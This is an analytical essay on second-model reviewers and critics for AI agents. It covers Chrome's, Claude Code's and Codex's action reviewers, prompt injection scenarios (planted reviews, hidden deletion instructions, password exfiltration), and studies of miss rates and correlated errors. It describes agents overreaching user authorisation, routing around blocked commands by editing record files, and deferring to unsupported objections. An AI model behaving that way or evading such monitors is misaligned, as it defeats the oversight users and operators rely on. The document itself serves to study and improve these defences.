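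A retry fixes a bad run on a task the agent can usually do, but the alarms mostly pointed to hard tasks and weak models, where a second attempt is likely to fail too. A tender critic could have the same flaw. If it has learned that complicated tenders often go wrong, it will send them back without telling the drafter which premise to fix. Requiring the critic to name the contradicted line in the packet guards against this.

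### When the drafter decides what to change

A critic that returns a draft has less power than one that replaces it, because the drafter writes the next version. The difference is smaller if the drafter gives in easily.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 difficult maths problems and revise once if a reviewer rejected its answer. The model got 52 right without review. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, it corrected 12 wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. All three that it then changed became wrong, and the damage was this small only because it kept the other 15 despite the rejections.

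The same resistance to criticism also wastes good advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a pipeline that has a dedicated reviewer with a group of agents that discuss and approve a shared answer. The pipeline reviewer's objections were right more often (86% against 64%). But useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the group. The group also solved more of the 4,181 maths problems (89.2% against 85.2%), though the two designs differ in too many ways to attribute this to the uptake of criticism alone. Making the solver explicitly acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy.

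#### A drafter that defers to an opinion

A drafter that gives in too easily creates a different problem. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, asked models to act as junior members of an audit team and estimate a figure in a company's accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid bills. Each model then received a message saying that someone considered its estimate too high or too low and asking it to reconsider, without giving a reason. The objector was a person described in the message, so the experiment had no critic model.

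Wang tested 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. In nine of them, an objection from the partner in charge moved the average estimate significantly more than a neutral request to confirm it. Objections from an equal-ranking colleague, or from a reviewer at another firm, did so in seven. The models were much firmer when the client's finance chief pushed for the company's own figure. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not move towards it in any trial. Hinting at a promotion or a job made the models give way less, and many reported the hint as a threat to their independence.

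When the GPT-6 models and Opus moved, they almost always moved towards the more cautious figure, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in both directions. A drafter that behaves like the GPT-6 models and Opus might drop Arden just because the critic expressed a worry about safety.

Wang argues that when the model defers to the reviewer's unsupported opinion, "the two checks collapse into one," and human review no longer adds an independent check. This is hard to notice in the written record because models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure from the case materials again and did not mention the reviewer. An officer who read only the final version would see two parties in agreement, so the office should keep the first draft and the critic's note with the revision.

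The cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment measured how much the models' figures moved. It doesn't show that the revised figures were worse. The models could respond to evidence, since supporting documents from the client substantially moved their initial estimates in most configurations. Wang proposes telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, not a reason to revise. Nobody has tested that instruction yet. It would apply Ali's principle to the drafter, which would change its recommendation only if the critic could point to something in the packet.

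### Choosing the critic's powers

| Power | Who makes the final decision | How a correct draft can suffer | How a manipulated draft can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Officer | The officer trusts a wrong comment | The officer ignores a right one |
| Return | Drafter, then officer | The drafter gives in to a wrong objection | The drafter repeats its claim |
| Block | Nobody, until someone lifts the block | The office misses its deadline | The system lets a later attempt through |
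| Replace | Critic | The critic chooses something worse | The critic keeps the draft |
| Send to a person | Officer or specialist | The person overrules it or takes too long | The person approves it without checking |

Blocking a bad action does not produce a good one, even though blocking seems the safest power because nothing happens while the block stands. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested blocking with two small models acting as airline and retail customer service agents. A verifier stopped tool calls that broke the rules and asked the agent to try again. It intervened in up to 94% of conversations, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the agent completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks.

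The block was also limited, because after three rejected attempts in a turn, the system let the last one through so that the conversation could continue. Products have their own limits on repeated denials, and an office needs to know what happens when its critic reaches one. In the tender, the award should then be held until a person has reviewed it.

Sending a case to a person costs that person's time, which the office can weigh against the cost of a mistake. In the model used by *Act or Escalate?* (2026), if an error costs $R$ times as much as a human check, an agent should escalate whenever its probability of being right is below

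$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

If a wrong award costs the office 20 times as much as the officer's check, the threshold is 95%. The rule assumes the probability is accurate, but in the restaurant audit, one reviewer's confidence was almost as high for its false alarms as for its correct approvals. An office without trustworthy probabilities can use fixed triggers instead, such as a missing register extract.

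For the boiler tender, the critic probably needs the power to return a draft with the contradicted line attached, and to hold the award until the drafter fixes the problem or a person takes over. It has little need for the power to replace the draft. If software can check the critic's proof that Arden is eligible and cheaper, the same software could apply the award rule itself. When the critic has no such proof, as when it judges the quality of a firm's work, its preference is not a good enough reason to overrule the drafter.

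## Reviewers in use: Chrome, Claude Code and Codex

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use second-model reviewers in their products, but to judge actions rather than recommendations. Before an agent clicks a button, runs a command or sends an email, a separate model compares the action with the user's request. The authorized packet is therefore mostly that request and a written policy, with little evidence like the register extract in the boiler tender.

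Google Cloud's semantic governance policies show both parts of such a packet. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. One policy allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses, so the judge model allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent then reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it and no policy allows it.

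Google tells customers to include in the agent's instructions the facts that a policy depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. Without that date, the judge couldn't check whether the results were still secret.

Chrome, Claude Code and Codex differ mainly in which actions they review and what the reviewer may read.

| | Chrome | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | User Alignment Critic | Auto mode classifier | Auto-review |
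| Actions reviewed | Each step the agent proposes in the browser | Most commands and outside connections, but not edits to project files | Requests to go beyond a restricted working area |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's goal and metadata about the action | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The conversation, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the request |
| What it does not receive | Raw web page content | The agent's messages and tool outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |

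### Chrome's critic and the unread page

Chrome's agent runs on Google's Gemini models and decides what to do next partly from the web pages it visits. Those pages may contain planted text, for example in a customer review. The User Alignment Critic is a separate Gemini model that checks each step after the agent has planned it. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot manipulate it directly. Parker doesn't list the metadata, but for a purchase it would presumably include the site, the item and the price. The critic judges only whether the action serves the user's stated goal.

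If the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it. Chrome separately prompts the user for confirmation before the agent visits a sensitive site such as a bank, signs in with a saved password, or takes a consequential action such as making a payment.

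*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the critic as isolated and given only metadata. Neither Berschadski nor Parker reports a catch rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders can assess the design but not how well it works.

Google's November 2026 account of Gemini's safeguards describes a similar reviewer, the Action Safety Agent. It can stop the agent and ask for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for a site or tool. A different component, Policy Guardian, reviews shell commands and file edits, applying fixed rules first and referring unclear cases to a model.

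Google's account does not mention the User Alignment Critic, so the Action Safety Agent may be its successor, a related system or a separate one. The agent also receives a history of steps, and Google doesn't say whether that history includes text from web pages, so we can't assume it is as isolated as the Chrome critic.

### What isolation costs

In an invented example, a user asks the agent to book the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on Friday. A travel site offers one at £90 and another at £140. An attacker has planted a customer review claiming that the airline has cancelled the £90 flight, so the agent chooses the £140 flight.

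The critic receives a proposed purchase of a £140 direct ticket from London to Lisbon on Friday, which matches the requested route and day. But the critic has not read the page, so it can't detect that a cheaper flight exists or that a review influenced the choice. The tender draft that compared only Brook and Calder had the same flaw, since everything in it was true but it omitted the best option.

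Chrome will try to pause before the payment, but a user who sees a reasonable fare has little reason to look for a lower one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that current confirmation messages rely on text from the model or the page, which an attacker can influence. It proposes reading the recipient, amount and other details directly from the form, and showing whether each came from the user's instruction or the page. This would help if planted text had changed the destination, because the user named Lisbon. It would help less with the choice of flight, because genuine fares would also be labeled as coming from the page.

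*SPIDES* (2026) describes the same problem on shopping sites, where one page contains both the shop's content and strangers' reviews. A review could trigger a purchase if the browser trusts the whole page, but distrusting the whole page means the user has to approve every consequential action.

A better packet would include the fares but leave out the reviews. For example, the critic could get the fares directly from the airline's booking system, much as the tender critic gets its register extract. This is hard to arrange for a browser that has to work on any website, though a council office can do it for one kind of decision.

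If the critic had the fares, it could catch the mistake from this one booking, because only one flight is the cheapest. If the user had asked for a "convenient" flight, both flights might be acceptable. The planted review could still have determined which one was booked, but nothing about the booking itself would be wrong.

### The limit of reviewing one run at a time

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about cases like this. Its main example is a meeting-scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times.

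Suppose the user has two free slots, 10 and 11. The assistant offers slot 10 when the user's busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential job interview. Each offer is fine on its own because both slots are free, but the choice between them depends on information about the interview that the assistant was not supposed to use.

Pandey and colleagues write the rule for any two runs, $t$ and $t'$, as

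$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \ \text{ and } \ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

$\mathrm{low}$ is the request and other open inputs, and $\mathrm{hi}$ is the sensitive context. $D$ picks out the part of that context the assistant may use, here whether each slot is free. The assistant's output is $\mathrm{obs}$, and $\alpha$ keeps the relevant part, such as the slot offered. The rule requires two runs with the same request and the same permitted information to produce the same relevant output.

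A single run can never break the rule, because any run has the same output as itself. A reviewer that receives one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run, so it catches no violations. Replacing it with a more capable model would not help.

A reviewer can avoid this result by comparing runs or by accepting false alarms, for example by blocking every offer once the assistant has read why the user is busy. The result applies only if the permitted information leaves the agent some choice. An agent that knows the fares has a choice when asked for "a convenient flight" but not when asked for "the cheapest flight". The theorem concerns what an agent discloses, so the flight example fits only if we treat the chosen flight as the output.

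#### Tests with models and agents

Pandey and colleagues also gave the scheduling problem to nine language models, running each of ten versions three times. When the models reviewed each action separately, eight never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 in a harmless version. All nine models always blocked an obvious attempt to forward information to an outsider.

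The same models did much better when they received both runs together. Eight flagged the difference in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Most of them had missed the problem earlier because they lacked the information to recognize it.

Agents may not often leak information in this way. In 80 scheduling trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, which puts the true rate below about 4%. An early analysis reported a leak, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots each time and only the wording differed.

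Other violations build up within a single run, and a reviewer can catch them if it tracks what has already been shared. In 22 of 60 runs of a calendar task, Qwen3-30B shared more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permitted on its own. When each action was checked against the purpose of the task, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total eliminated these violations without blocking any harmless runs.

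In the flight example, comparing runs would mean having the agent search again without the customer reviews. The Provenance Gate described earlier similarly repeats a decision without outside comments. But an agent may choose differently the second time by chance. Pandey and colleagues show that when an agent's behaviour is partly random, no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty.

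### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls a classifier decides whether to approve these actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the system in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for its actions, which was the risk tested in the earlier experiments on displayed reasoning. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because planted text usually arrives through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never reads the file,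 but it receives the command that would send the passwords, and the user's messages contain no request to send them.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at judging overreaching actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

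As in Chrome, isolation has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this because isolation protects against planted text.

The packet's policy section has more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying data, weakening security and bypassing reviews. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. If the agent chooses a step on its own, the classifier should treat it as unauthorized until the user approves it.

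The agent can read and search files without review by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

#### Two stages and their error rates

The first stage of the review gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information but reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of its own data.

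| | Harmless actions blocked, real traffic (10,000 calls) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through more dangerous actions. This may be a good tradeoff for a tool that checks thousands of commands but a bad one for an office that makes a few large awards a year, where a false alarm does little harm compared with a wrong contract.

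The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. That action is related to the request, but the user never authorized it. The tender draft that added a three-year contract to a request for one year also went beyond what was authorized.

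When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm often requires only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. If Claude Code is running without a user, it stops.

The agent can also delegate work to a subagent. Inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that the main agent invented would look authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover, while the user's real messages are still available. The classifier also reviews what the subagent did before its results return to the main agent.

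### Why an independent test found so many misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests and reported a miss rate of 81.0%, nearly five times Anthropic's figure of 17%. The requests involved deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each request, the researchers set in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes.

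| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits the classifier never received | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

File edits made up 36.8% of all the changes. The test projects kept their records, which listed jobs and stored files, in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record instead. Auto mode allows such edits without review, so it could block the command to cancel a job but let the agent remove the same job from the file.

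But unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the gap, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions it did review. The larger reason is that Ji and colleagues built a stress test in which permitted and forbidden items looked very similar. In one case, the agent could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier received the command but not the output that described the jobs, so it often had no way to know which cancellations were allowed.

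Vague wording does not seem to be the main cause of the misses. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between. The classifier was stricter when the request concerned systems in live use. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Auto mode helped slightly over whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the classifier and 29.7% with no permission checks.

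Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from mistakes in ordinary work. They tested one agent model, ran each request once, and used another Claude model to label the actions. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Their result shows that the 17% would be a poor guide for work in which the right and wrong targets differ by one letter, but it does not estimate how often auto mode fails in daily use.

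Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. It now checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and it receives the repository's state before a command that could discard unsaved work. This restores some evidence to the packet without including everything the agent has read.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested these changes with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

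### The comparison with human approvers

A 17% miss rate looks bad compared with a careful person's, but most people may not be that careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring.

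| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

The gap is large enough that small flaws in the experiment are unlikely to explain it. But the testers had nothing at stake, and an engineer working on a live system might read more closely. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the near-identical targets that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side, so the results show only which side caught more.

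Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some independent evidence that human reviewers grow less strict. It studied people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rates rose by about 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. Because the rise was similar across agents, it seems to come from the reviewers rather than from improvements in one agent's code. The sample had only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and reviewing code is a different task from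 approving commands.

The officer who signs the boiler contract may be more attentive than these figures suggest. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People apparently push back when they have a proposal to read and a real choice to make, and a tender recommendation is more like a plan than one of a long series of permission prompts.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

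### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. It needs permission for anything beyond that, such as using the network or changing files elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent decides whether to grant permission, but it never reviews what the first agent does within the sandbox.

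Codex's reviewer receives more information than the reviewers in Chrome and Claude Code. OpenAI says it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. OpenAI leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it, which the Claude Code classifier that Ji and colleagues tested could not do. This added access also means that it reads text an attacker may have written.

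After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. It must not try to reach the same result by another route. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. A user can override one denial to allow one retry of the same action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

#### Approval rates and safety tests

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own figures to illustrate the company's internal use of the reviewer across 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

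OpenAI reports an approval rate of 99.1% for requests that reached the reviewer and 99.93% for all actions. The second figure is higher mainly because it includes actions inside the sandbox, which did not go to the reviewer. Neither figure measures how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

The approval rate also leaves the reviewer's false alarm rate uncertain. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. If all those approvals were right, the reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of the requests. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those denials may have been correct.

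For catch rates, OpenAI used other tests, mostly with synthetic cases.

| OpenAI's test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three types of attack | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all types | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The 99.3% rate excludes attacks that delete or tamper with data, and including them lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it considered them not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as a success if the reviewer would reject at least one of its actions, which is easier than catching every harmful action.

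OpenAI's 90.3% on overreaching actions can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used cases from real sessions. OpenAI also found in testing that attackers can mislead the reviewer.

#### Codex and Claude Code on the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. In auto mode, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

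These results show little about Claude Code's reviewer, because the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average even with every permission check switched off, leaving the reviewer almost nothing to catch. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode, and the rate was more than two thirds lower with Auto-review. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

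Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection instead of each company's own connection, which has additional safeguards. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) would like to believe Anthropic's result but has asked for more independent confirmation.

Trajectory Labs let each agent respond to the attacks first, so a reviewer saw a harmful action only if its own agent had already been misled. Comparing the reviewers rather than the agents would require giving both reviewers the same harmful and harmless actions and counting the errors.

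## Whether a second model's review is independent of the first

In Chrome, Claude Code and Codex, the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent it reviews. That could be a weakness, because an email that leads the drafter to drop Arden may also lead a closely related reviewer to approve the result. An office could buy its reviewer from another company, but the two models can still have other things in common.

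### What the two models can share

A critic can be independent of the drafter in four ways. It can have a different context, without the conversation and reasoning that produced the draft. It can be a different model, with different weights and perhaps a different developer. It can have different information, such as the tender packet but not the office mailbox. And it can judge without deference, meaning it would object to a bad recommendation whoever made it.

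A second call can have some of these without the others:

| Reviewer | Context | Model | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session of the drafter's model, given the packet and the draft | Different | Same | Different |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Different | Same developer | Different |
| Codex's Auto-review | Mostly shared | Same developer | Mostly shared |
| Program chair in the simulated conference | Different | Apparently the same | Same |
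| Another company's model, given the whole mailbox | Different | Different | Same |

The office chooses the context, the model and the information when it sets up the review, but it has to test for deference. For example, the simulated program chair's near-total agreement with the area chair could have come from deference or from both making the same mistakes independently.

The table also shows why the advice to use a different model is incomplete. A reviewing model from another company that reads the stranger's email may be easier to mislead than a fresh session of the drafter's own model that reads only the packet.

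### How often both models fail

Suppose an attacker plants text in many tenders. It misleads the drafter in a share $p$ of them, and the critic would pass a manipulated draft in a share $q$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures, both models fail in a share

$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

The formula is exact for two models and follows from the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't. The covariance is the rate of joint failure minus $pq$, and the square root is the product of the two standard deviations.

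If the text misleads the drafter in 10% of cases and would mislead the critic in 20%, the square root is 0.12.

| Correlation | Both fail | Misled drafts that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

In every row, the drafter fails in 10% of cases and the critic in 20%. If the office tested its critic on manipulated drafts for all the tenders, including those where the real drafter had resisted the attack, it would measure a catch rate of 80% whatever the correlation. But at a correlation of 0.5, the critic would catch only one in five of the drafts that the attack had actually changed. With these failure rates, the correlation can't exceed 0.67, because the two models can't fail together more often than the drafter fails.

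### An experiment with reviewers from three companies

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 30 artifacts contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function.

The experiment had 900 sessions, 90 in each of ten conditions. In four conditions, Claude reviewed its own work: in the original session, in that session a second time, as a sub-agent that also received the original request, or in a fresh session with only the finished artifact. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, with or without the original request.

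No outside model clearly beat the fresh session of Claude. On F1, a score that rewards finding the planted errors and penalizes every other finding, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and the fresh session scored 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, scored 24.0% when it had the original request, below the 27.1% that Claude scored in its original session.

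The benefit of a different model appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted the errors that at least one of them had found.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The gain of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). These figures come from the first run of each condition and are the best that either kind of pair achieved. But across all runs, even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more than the best pair of Claude sessions.

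The two models still missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses is roughly 0.31.

#### Difference or capability

The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was a good reviewer. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts with no failed sessions. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). So the experiment shows that replacing one Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review helped, but not that it helped because the models differ.

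Some descriptive evidence also suggests that different models find different errors. Of the errors that either of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing only Claude's context and whether it saw the request did not reduce the overlap, which was 60% between its fresh and original sessions. Song points out that models can also overlap less because one of them finds fewer errors.

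Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with customer service agents in *No Action Without a NOD*. In their system, a reviewer called the Director checks consequential actions, such as placing an order, against the dialogue and a written record of the task. Running the Director on GPT-5.1 instead of the agent's own smaller model raised average task success across six agent models from 47.4% to 54.9% in retail and from 40.0% to 43.8% for an airline.

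GPT-5.1 was both a different model and a much stronger one. One of the six agents ran on GPT-OSS-20B, which, like GPT-5.1, is from OpenAI. With the stronger Director, its success rate on the retail tasks rose from 55.3% to 61.7%, about as much as for most of the agents running on other developers' models. This suggests that capability mattered more than the developer, though a single model is weak evidence. The failures here were broken rules and misunderstood requests, and none involved planted text.

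#### Limits of the cross-model experiment

Song excluded 44 of the 900 sessions. Fourteen were failed calls to outside models. The other 30 were one run of Claude reviewing in its original session. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. The comparison of pairs above doesn't include that run, but the remaining Claude reviews also have no raw output to check against.

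Song is the sole author, and the artifacts and the Claude reviews come from Song's earlier preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The software compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the planted errors Claude found.

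For a model that reviews tender recommendations, the largest gap in this evidence is that the errors were planted defects, not attempts to persuade the reviewers of something false. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted the errors on instruction in separate sessions, so the drafter hadn't fallen for them either. The correlation of 0.31 therefore describes two reviewers missing the same defect, not how often a critic approves a claim that has just misled the drafter.

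### The same model in a fresh session

A fresh session of the drafter's model is cheap and easy to set up, and some evidence supports using one for review. Song's original report, based on one run, found it significantly better than review in the original session. The advantage shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant after excluding the questionable run and averaging the rest. But reviewing twice in the original session did significantly worse, at 21.7%, than using a fresh session.

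A 2025 study by Tsui, cited in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), offers stronger support. On average, 14 open models let through 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. The medical-record defence relies on a similar ability to recognize a bad claim presented separately.

The drafter's own model may also have better knowledge of the subject. On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1 in Song's experiment, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 42.1% against Claude's 24.5%. About 9% of the outside models' false alarms appeared to reflect gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. A model reviewing a tender recommendation might make the same mistake about a new certificate scheme that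 was not in its training data.

A model tends to be too lenient with its own mistakes, even when it isn't told which model made them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test in which models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Every verifier was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

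*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across 37 models and nine sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The study measured the gain from review as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of answers that were right before review. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. It was also smaller when the solver and checker tended to give similar answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

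One possible reason is that recent models already check their work while writing it, which leaves less for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors studied were ordinary ones, and the checkers had only the question and the answer, without a packet.

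### How alike the errors of different companies' models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the standard reference on this question, compares more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

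The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, whereas the formula's $\rho$ depends on how often they fail on the same question. Both matter to the office. If the drafter and the critic each make a mistake about the tender but only the drafter prefers Brook, the critic will probably still object.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to making a recommendation. They measured how far each model's ratings deviated from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these deviations correlated at about 0.65. The researchers note that such ratings are subjective, so some deviations may not be errors.

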